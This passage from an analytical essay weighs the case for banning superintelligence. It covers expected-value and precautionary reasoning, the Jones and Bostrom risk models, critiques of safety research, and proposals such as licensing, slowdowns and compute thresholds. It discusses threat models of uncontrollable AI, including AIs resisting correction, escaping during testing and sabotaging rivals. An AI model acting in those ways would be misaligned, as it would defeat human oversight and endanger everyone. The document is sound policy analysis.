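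Counting future people makes *L* enormous, but it can also make *B* enormous. If a well-controlled superintelligence would improve every later century, the benefit grows with the number of centuries, and the ratio between *L* and *B* may hardly change. Getting those benefits sooner matters much less, though. Curing cancer ten years earlier matters a great deal to people who would die in those ten years, but very little to a civilisation that lasts a million years. Counting future people is therefore a strong reason to delay superintelligence until it is safer, but a much weaker reason never to build it.

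### Ruin and recoverable loss

*Ruin* is a loss that no later gains can make up for. Suppose a bet has a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing $50. Anyone with enough savings should take it as often as possible, because a thousand rounds earn $490 on average.

If the loss is death instead of $50 and a hundred people play once each, about one of them dies. If one person plays a hundred times, the chance of surviving is only 37%, and a player who dies in the tenth round never collects the winnings from the other ninety. Humanity is like the single player because it has no other copies to carry on.

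In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They rely partly on the argument from unlimited time. They also reject the excuse that a risk is a one-off, since anyone who accepts one risk for that reason could accept the next for the same reason. That warning is fair, but a government could keep track of the risks already taken, and accept one risk but refuse the next because humanity had reached the limit of the total risk it should take.

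Taleb and colleagues apply a strict *precautionary principle* to risks of ruin. They argue that nobody should take an action that might cause severe harm worldwide unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and that its supporters must prove this. The principle covers only harm that could spread everywhere and be irreversible. They therefore want severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider more limited and better understood. Superintelligence seems to fit their criteria at least as well as genetically modified crops do.

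The argument for ignoring the benefits of superhuman AI is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm adds up to an infinite loss, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. But a benefit that lasts forever, such as a permanent end to disease, would then be infinite too, and a permanent ban might prevent it. Treating ruin as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to compare two options that both carry some risk of it. A 1% chance of ruin would be as bad as a 90% chance, which is absurd.

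Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Neither superintelligence nor a war to prevent it has a record like that. A more usable version of their rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total chance of ruin and consider other benefits only to break a tie. This version can favor a 1% risk over a 90% one, but it would also require people to give up every cure and other benefit that superintelligence might bring to cut the risk by one in a billion.

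Governments usually adopt a milder precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration, an environmental agreement, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the law professors Martin and Kelly apply the principle to artificial general intelligence, which they describe as far more intelligent than humans at every kind of problem. They think the principle applies even if the chance of disaster is low, but instead of a ban they ask for a binding treaty that sets the conditions under which developers work, with reporting and verification.

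### The least bad worst case

Another rule, which decision theorists call *maximin*, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate them. If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst result of a ban is that people keep dying of today's diseases, the rule selects the ban however unlikely extinction is.

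Judging options only by their worst outcomes makes a ban look safer than it is. Under a ban, somebody might still build a superintelligence in secret, or states might fight a nuclear war over enforcement. If either could end humanity, banning and not banning have the same worst outcome, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The same problem arises in everyday decisions, since someone who stays at home to avoid being hit by a car could still die in a fire.

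The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only when the chances are largely unknown, the safe option is good enough that people care little about doing better, and the alternatives have outcomes that nobody could accept. A ban might meet these conditions if it were sure to be peaceful and effective. But people dying of an illness that superintelligence might cure would still dispute that the safe option is good enough.

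### Extinction risk against war risk

A ban reduces the total risk of disaster only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of other equally bad outcomes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of extinction from superintelligence is 10% without a ban and still 5% with one, because somebody might break it. If enforcing the ban adds a 2% chance of a war that people consider equally bad, the ban lowers the total risk from 10% to 7%. But if the ban only cuts the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, the same risk of war raises the total from 2% to 3%.

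A ban can therefore be justified even if extinction is far from certain, but not every small chance of extinction justifies one. The stakes are equally high in both cases, but the cases differ in how much risk the ban removes compared with how much it adds.

The result also depends on how bad the war would be. If it would be only a tenth as bad as extinction, because most of humanity would survive and rebuild, its 2% chance counts as 0.2 points, and even the second ban gains 0.8 points. The lost benefits of superintelligence count against a ban. If giving them up is as bad as a four-point rise in extinction risk, the first ban is one point worse than no ban instead of three points better.

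### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) illustrates the best-known problem with multiplying small chances by huge stakes. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ten trillion extra years of happy life is worth ten years on average, which is worth far more than a wallet. If value has no upper limit, the mugger can always name a reward big enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts.

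Bostrom's 2013 calculation could be abused in a similar way. It implies that a project with a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction is worth more than one certain to save a million people, and almost anyone can claim such a chance for a favourite project. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström takes the danger from AI very seriously, but in *Full speed ahead!* he recalls writing in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such figures literally.

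The charge of Pascal's mugging, that a tiny chance of a huge loss is being allowed to dictate what we do, is a good objection to anyone who thinks any chance of extinction above zero justifies a ban, as Yampolskiy does when he rejects everything short of 100% safety. But it is a bad objection to people who put the chance at 10%, because homeowners reasonably insure against fires that are much less likely than that.

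A tiny chance of extinction can also be a reason to build superintelligence, since there is some minute chance that only a superintelligence could save humanity from a danger nobody has thought of. The loss would be just as great in either case, so someone who considers only its size cannot tell which chance matters more.

People could justify refusing the mugger by ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff, or by denying that value can grow without limit. But any cutoff is arbitrary, and somebody could divide a large risk into many small ones that each fall below it.

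### Judgements, not frequencies

Every figure for the chance of extinction from superhuman AI is somebody's judgement, because there is no record of civilisations that built it from which to calculate a rate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey gave extinction only as an example of such an outcome, so its figures may also include disasters that people would survive. Scher and colleagues also quote Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

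Averaging experts' estimates does not settle their disagreement. Suppose we trust four experts equally, and they put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 90%. The average is about 25%, but without the last expert it would be below 4%. An expected-value argument for a ban may therefore depend mostly on how much weight to give the most pessimistic experts.

Taleb and colleagues consider uncertainty a reason for more caution, because evidence of ruin arrives too late to help. They are right that the lack of past extinctions is not reassuring. But people are just as uncertain about the chance that a ban would lead to war, and they can't learn that from experience without suffering the war either. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for caution about a ban as well as about building superhuman AI.

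### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, he assumes that AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, compared with a historical American rate of 2%, and that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He admits that the risk figure is made up. From American data he estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

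If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction a year and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, using it for a year brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so people should keep using it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so they should never use the AI.

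When to stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and society should use the AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, wealth can improve a year of life only up to a limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

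In his second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. He assumes that without the AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each of four versions of this model.

| Result if AI succeeds | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
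| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth, half as many deaths | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited wealth, half as many deaths | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1% when *γ* is 2, because it raises the value of a year of life only from 6 units, at today's consumption, to 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level, they should accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after allowing for the delay, so the limit is one in fourteen.

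The value of a longer life has no such ceiling. If AI halved the death rate, people would live 200 years on average instead of 100, and that would justify an extinction risk of over 25% even when *γ* is 3. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks *γ* is 2 should therefore refuse a superintelligence that only makes people rich, but accept one that also doubles their lifespan.

Jones also gave the future more weight and found that this does not always favour caution. With unlimited wealth, unchanged death rates and a *γ* of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would approach zero if people hardly discounted the future. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

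His model leaves out safety research, which could make waiting worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die before long.

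In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they can expect about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the chance of extinction is *p*, building it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40. By this measure, superintelligence is worth building if *p* is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years to the original 40, the limit is 33%.

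The 97% figure depends on valuing a year in a person's thirteenth century of life as much as a year in the next decade. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%. That is still far above the 10% that many advocates of a ban call unacceptable.

He then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year and future years are not discounted, the best time to launch is immediately for an initial risk of 5%, after eight months for 20%, and after about nine years for 50%. By his formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die of other causes.

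In more elaborate versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. The best course is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because real pauses can go wrong in ways the models leave out.

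### Whether humanity's survival matters in itself

Häggström objects that this leaves out what people want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. His claim about most people is a guess, but his point about consent is serious, because a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, while a company that builds superintelligence chooses for everyone. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can inform the decision no matter who should make it.

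A critic argued that, under Bostrom's approach, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view among several, and that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about all possible future people. The critic responded that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive has a happy life.

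Another commenter doubted that concern for humanity's future outweighs people's interest in their own and their families' lives. The commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find extinction uniquely bad.

Bostrom's simple model can show how strong that concern would have to be. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as an extra 40 years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The acceptable risk then falls only from 97% to 94%. For it to fall to 10%, each person would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 12,200 years of life. But if people discount future years by 3% a year, they would only need to value it about six times as much as the rest of their own life, and many parents might say they do.

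Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but in the second the survivors can have children and rebuild. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but cannot offset extinction this way. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this would lower the risk they should accept.

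### The dangers of going without

A world without superintelligence also carries a small risk of catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could protect people from engineered diseases and help states avoid war, and he expects such dangers to grow as other technologies advance. Supporters of a ban can answer that narrow AI might provide some of this protection, for example by designing vaccines.

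In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighs the risk of launching a superintelligence against the other dangers that build up while people wait. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research raises humanity's chance of survival by more than those dangers lower it. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

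As another invented example, suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them. If launching one carries a 10% risk of extinction that safety research never reduces, the other dangers take about 105 years to add up to the same risk. A ban therefore lowers the total risk of extinction over periods shorter than that but raises it over longer ones.

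If a 10% launch risk instead falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity has the best chance of surviving by waiting about 22 years, until the risk is down to 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's simple model, because the model includes the people who would die of old age and disease during those 22 years but not the generations that extinction would prevent.

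## Whether a ban is the only response left

Even if nobody will ever control a superintelligence perfectly, showing that a ban is the only rational response requires showing that every alternative is worse. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. People might ban the research. Powerful AIs might have goals that leave humanity alone. Or people might reliably find and disable the AIs whose goals are dangerous. The first would be luck, but safety researchers are working on the last two, so anyone who calls a ban the only option has to show that this work will fail or make matters worse.

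### Whether partial safety measures help

Tamlyn Hunt, who wrote the Scientific American article calling for a global pause, asked OpenAI's head of AI safety, Jan Leike, whether safety measures had to be essentially perfect. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that things are either "good enough" or not.

Engineers often make a system safe enough by combining several imperfect protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is worse than the 1% from the single technique. Real cases probably lie in between, since some of the techniques may rest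 on the same false assumption.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. They recommended more research on techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest, even if each is less reliable alone. They left out monitoring and safety testing, which might add more varied protection.

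Hunt objected that a superintelligence would find any gap, so imperfect safeguards only encourage people to build more powerful AI. Yampolskiy was less dismissive and told Hunt that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought the increase was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

Neither pair of numbers accounts for Hunt's worry that safety research might make people more willing to build the AI. Let *q* be the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and *s* the chance that it is safe if they do. The chance of catastrophe is then *q*(1 − *s*), which is 49.5% if *q* is 50% and *s* is 1%. Raising *s* to 2% helps only if *q* stays below about 50.5%, so a little false confidence could cancel the benefit. But if *q* starts at 50% and research raises *s* from 50% to 90%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 10% even if somebody is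 then certain to build one. Hunt's argument is therefore much stronger for someone who already thinks safety research is nearly hopeless.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safety measures may be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

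Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

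It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues do not apply this to all safety measures, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not obviously lead to a more dangerous scalpel. They present the argument as a puzzle for people who want to keep AI safety and invite them to decide which premise to reject.

The first premise is false if safety improves fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues think that is unlikely because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that safety requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, even a brief period in which the power to harm is greater could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain, since the yearly risk could fall fast enough to leave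 a good chance of never having one. Some protections, such as cutting the power, also don't require precision.

Even so, giving up certainty may not be enough to answer the argument. Suppose the first failure would kill 100,000 people without safety measures and 10 million with them, because the measures would delay it. They would then reduce expected deaths in the first failure only if they had more than a 99% chance of preventing it altogether.

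The second premise is easier to reject. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that there may be a limit to how bad a fall can be. Once the climber is so high that a fall would kill her, chalk delays the fall without making it worse (though they suggest that an AI might do worse than kill everyone). Some measures also make a failure less harmful, just as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and let her slow her fall.

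The second premise also assumes that a worse first disaster means a worse future overall. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI is different because later disasters are not certain, and an early one might prompt people to prevent them.

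This reply is reasonable, but much depends on what people do after an early failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas developers still know how to build the AI after a disaster. If they fix the fault and carry on, abandoning safety measures adds early disasters without preventing the later, larger ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures are bad for one climb, they are bad for every climb. That would follow if each new AI started from the bottom again, but developers build on what they have learned.

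The third premise is plausible for safety measures that make AI easier to sell, but not for ones that slow its development. A commenter on the LessWrong page *ai safety a climb to armageddon* objected that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, a pause or halt, which is like asking the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues do mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of their argument.

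However, a ban could also satisfy the third premise. If it broke down after thirty years of progress in computer chips, the first dangerous AI might be much more powerful than one built today. Anyone who uses the climber argument to reject safety research in favour of a ban therefore has to explain why the argument does not also apply to the ban.

### Nielsen on control and power

In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment is the wrong main goal, even if it succeeds. He worries less about whether people or machines control a superintelligence than about how much destructive power it provides. It might discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. A well-behaved AI would refuse to share the recipe, but armies, open-source groups or criminals could build versions that would share it.

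Nielsen compares this to fire safety. Designing safer matches isn't enough to make a city safe, because safety also depends on the surroundings, including building codes and fire brigades that developed over centuries. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, about five times the $55 billion it still lost to fire.

Nielsen also thinks alignment research speeds up the development of dangerous AI. One of his examples is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race to build more powerful systems. He concludes that companies will pay for alignment anyway, because customers want obedient products, and that people who care about safety should usually work on what the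 market does not provide.

Companies pay for alignment that customers notice, but they have less reason to pay for methods that would keep a superintelligence safe in situations no customer has yet encountered. Some alignment research may therefore be the kind of neglected work that Nielsen recommends. This is consistent with his view, because he objects to making alignment the main goal, not to every alignment project.

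A bigger difficulty is that aligned AIs might defend people against the recipes for ruin. Nielsen answers that some technologies are much easier to use for attack than to defend against, and that other groups will build AIs with different aims unless one organisation dominates the world. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if one AI or organisation will dominate, its alignment matters most. Nielsen, who called the question "genuinely very complicated", replied that alignment would still be only part of the goal, and that the research has probably made such domination less likely, but also sooner if it happens.

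If Nielsen is right, a superintelligence could be disastrous even if people controlled it perfectly, so the case for a ban does not depend on premise 2. But a ban limited to superintelligence might not be enough. A narrow AI that is superhuman only at biology could also find a recipe for ruin, and Yampolskiy wants to keep narrow AI.

Nielsen does not conclude that a ban is the only option. When asked what to do instead of alignment, he wrote, "I wish I knew." His suggestions include a pause or slowdown, new institutions to govern technology, and stronger defences outside the AI companies.

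### Leahy's argument from the easier machine

In April 2026, Connor Leahy of ControlAI argued that people can build a safe superintelligence only under a global ban on building one. This argument for a ban does not depend on control being impossible.

He begins by assuming that somebody has a research plan that would produce a superintelligence they could control. To carry it out, they would have to learn a great deal about how intelligence works and how to build it. Building a superintelligence that nobody can control takes only part of that knowledge, so it will become possible first. Somebody will then do it, perhaps the researchers themselves by accident, a rival who has read their papers, or a former employee. The plan can succeed only if something prevents everyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence in the meantime.

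The argument depends on an unsafe machine being easier to build than a safe one, and that isn't true of every technology. Physicists built the first controlled nuclear reactor in 1942, two and a half years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb, because the bomb needed material that was much harder to produce. In AI, some progress towards control has also made systems more useful. A company gains little from an AI that ignores instructions, so it has to solve part of the control problem to have a product.

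Leahy's supporters can answer that companies will solve only the part of the control problem that affects sales. An AI can follow instructions well enough to write software and still be unsafe once it has the power to disobey.

Leahy's argument could fail in other ways. A project might keep its discoveries secret, although it would have to do so almost perfectly. Researchers might find a kind of safe superintelligence whose design reveals nothing useful about building an unsafe one. Or an unsafe superintelligence might come first but gain power slowly enough for people to build a safe, stronger rival. This resembles Barak's idea that aligned AIs could outnumber unaligned ones, but it would also require the first AI to fail to sabotage its rival. Each of these would be hard to achieve, but all of them must fail for Leahy to be right that only a global ban makes sense.

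If he is right, it would be dangerous to lift the ban once researchers learn how to build a safe superintelligence, because by then they would also know more about building an unsafe one. States would have to allow one closely supervised project and keep the ban on everyone else. His argument therefore leads to a monopoly, whereas Yampolskiy's permanent ban would have no exceptions.

### The three filters

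Leahy's colleague Alex Amadori agrees with his argument and adds two more dangers. In *The Three Filters*, a 2026 essay giving his personal views, Amadori claims that almost every plan to survive superintelligence fails at one of three points.

The first filter is war. A country that cannot rule out that its adversary is building a superintelligence will attack before it loses the chance. The second is misalignment. Competition pushes developers to cut corners, so somebody builds a superintelligence before anyone has learned to make one safe, and it kills everyone. The third is success. Whoever controls the first safe superintelligence could take permanent control of the world, and Amadori trusts no company or government with that power. He thinks the only way through all three is for states to continually verify that nobody is building a superintelligence.

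A plan that deals only with alignment leaves the dangers of war and tyranny untouched. Amadori's filters are therefore a useful test, but he is too confident about how often other plans would fail it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, although it had good reason to fear a Soviet bomb. A superintelligence might give its owner a far greater advantage than nuclear weapons did, but governments might also doubt the threat, disagree about it, or fear war more than the threat.

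Amadori also argues that technical research makes the second filter worse. Progress in safety depends on slow human judgement, he says, while AI can improve its own abilities much faster. He concludes that a tool that reveals how a model works would help people make the model more powerful sooner than it helped them make it safe. This isn't true of every tool. Researchers who find the part of a model that stores instructions for making a bomb know what to remove, but if they find that a model has no part for doing calculus, they still don't know what to add.

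A ban has to pass the same filters. States could suspect one another of cheating, which might lead to the war that Amadori fears. Any group that succeeded in breaking the ban would have been willing to run a secret, illegal project, and most people would not choose such a group to control a superintelligence. Amadori concedes that a ban "doesn't solve the problem indefinitely", but thinks it would give people extra decades to work out what to do next.

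That is a good argument for a ban, but he applies a different test to other plans. He wrote that a global ban is the only situation in which he is *sure* superintelligence won't kill everyone. A ban that may fail after a few decades doesn't offer that certainty either, so people have to compare how much time each plan would gain and what its downsides would be.

### One builder anywhere

Leahy and Amadori both rely on premise 5, that one builder anywhere is enough to bring the loss on everyone. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI gives the same reason for wanting a global treaty. Leahy and Alfour also use it in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* to reject a ban on new data centres in the United States, since dangerous AI could still be built under such a ban.

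Preventing an AI catastrophe is what economists call a *weakest-link* problem. If every farmer on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, and raising the others does not help. Suppose four careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 33%. Making the four careful companies perfectly safe reduces it only to 30%, while stopping the fifth reduces it to about 4%.

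Other dangers work the opposite way. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, one country with a good enough rocket can save everybody, so the best effort decides the result. Superintelligence would be like this if the first safe one could protect the world from all the unsafe ones that came later. Premise 5 therefore depends both on how dangerous a superintelligence is and on how well others can defend themselves against it.

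Defenders might win if attacks need huge amounts of computing power that only well-protected AIs have, or if people can harden their networks and detect new diseases quickly. They are much less likely to win if a small, cheap AI could help somebody start a pandemic, because they would have to protect billions of people. The balance may differ between kinds of attack, in which case safety would depend mostly on the kind that is hardest to defend against.

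A lead could also weaken premise 5, but others would still be building superhuman AI. A company that is a year ahead can spend that year on safety, but its rivals will then reach the same point. The year has a lasting benefit only if the company uses it to find safety methods cheap enough for everyone to adopt, to build defences against less careful rivals, or to persuade states to stop them. Scher warned that some plans to stay ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

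A weakest-link problem is also much easier to manage if only a handful of companies could build a superintelligence than if thousands could. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes it so hard to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the pressure of the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. An agreement among them would not bind newcomers, but it might gain time while few newcomers could catch up.

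### What the alternatives assume about control

People who favor alternatives to a permanent ban disagree about whether superhuman AI can be controlled, and under what conditions. They also make different assumptions about other AI developers.

| Proposal | Assumption about control | Assumption about other builders |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban (Yampolskiy) | It will always fail in the end | States can stop them indefinitely |
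| Halt until AI can proceed safely (Scher and colleagues) | It may be possible, but developers are not ready | States can stop them for as long as the research takes |
| Ban on all but a safe project (Leahy) | It is possible but harder than building an unsafe AI | States can stop them even once they know how to build one |
| Limits on combining abilities (Aguirre) | It is possible if the AI lacks at least one of three abilities | They will not add the missing ability |
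| Licensing (Tegmark) | Each developer has to show that it is possible | Every country with capable developers requires a licence |
| Coordinated slowing (*Pacing the Frontier*) | It is possible if safety research gets enough time | They slow down too, or are far enough behind |

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting AIs that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. An AI with only one or two of these traits can still be very useful. A self-driving car is autonomous but has a narrow job, while a system that answers scientists' questions can be intelligent and general without acting on its own. Aguirre thinks people can control such tools even if they could not control an AI with all three traits.

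Dung and Mai describe a Scientist AI, based on a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, that would explain observations and answer questions rather than pursue goals. If it worked, people could have much of the benefit of advanced AI without giving it a reason to resist correction. But once an AI is general and intelligent enough, somebody may be able to make it autonomous by adding fairly simple software that lets it act on its own answers. Aguirre's limits would have to prevent this modification as well as the original development. The limits also do less to address Nielsen's worry, since a tool with no goals could still answer a dangerous question.

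The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, prefers that governments license AI roughly as they license medicines. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system was safe enough before releasing it. Tegmark debated this in 2025 with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball doubted that regulators could define superintelligence properly or know in advance what developers should have to prove about such a general technology. He also worried that a licensing system would block useful AI.

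Ball's worry is more serious for AI than for medicines, because a medicine has a specific purpose and doctors can test it on a small group first. But if it is hard to say what "safe" means, it is also harder to trust a developer who claims to have built a safe AI. Licensing would amount to a permanent ban if regulators demanded certainty that an AI was safe, because they would never issue a licence. If they accepted a risk of, say, one in a million, the ban on superintelligence would last only until somebody could meet that standard. A licence required only for release would also come too late if the AI could escape during testing.

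The 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* calls for a coordinated slowdown rather than a ban. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models what a slowdown would have to achieve. He considers two promises a regulator might make: to keep the monthly risk of losing control below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival cannot take the lead.

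Gan takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. At full speed, development from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without better safety knowledge, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. A company that spent all its computing power on safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months and meet the ceiling in about 17 months. The company has 30 months in all, but it also needs computing power to develop the AI.

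One way to do both is to spend all the computing power on safety at first and then develop the AI at the normal speed. This works because computing power keeps growing. In the model it quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for such a plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

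Slowing down does not reduce the danger by itself. Gan's model includes what Bostrom called step risks, which come with each advance, and state risks, which build up over time. A slower company takes the same steps over more months, so the total risk goes up unless it uses the extra time to make its AIs safer. A pause spent only on serving more customers would therefore add to the risk.

An 8% risk is far below 75%, but many supporters of a ban would still find it unacceptable. The result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If the research is only half as productive as Gan's numbers imply, the company needs about 34 months of it to meet the ceiling, more than the 30 it has. The company must accept more danger or wait longer, which it can do safely only if its rivals wait too. The less productive the research is, the longer they all have to wait. If research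 cannot make a superintelligence safe enough, a slowdown that keeps to the ceiling becomes a ban.

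## What a ban would prohibit and how it would be checked

A ban needs a rule that inspectors can apply before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, because testing whether a finished AI outperforms people at everything would come too late. The usual choice is to measure the amount of computation used to train an AI, since large training runs take thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

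MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. In it, Scher and colleagues draft an international agreement under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting AI development well short of superintelligence.

### Two limits on training

The agreement sets two *compute thresholds*, based on the number of calculations used to train an AI. These are measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Nobody could train an AI with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval, and officials would monitor the work. Smaller projects would need no permission.

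The upper limit is low by recent standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another with that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Negotiators could change both the upper and lower limits.

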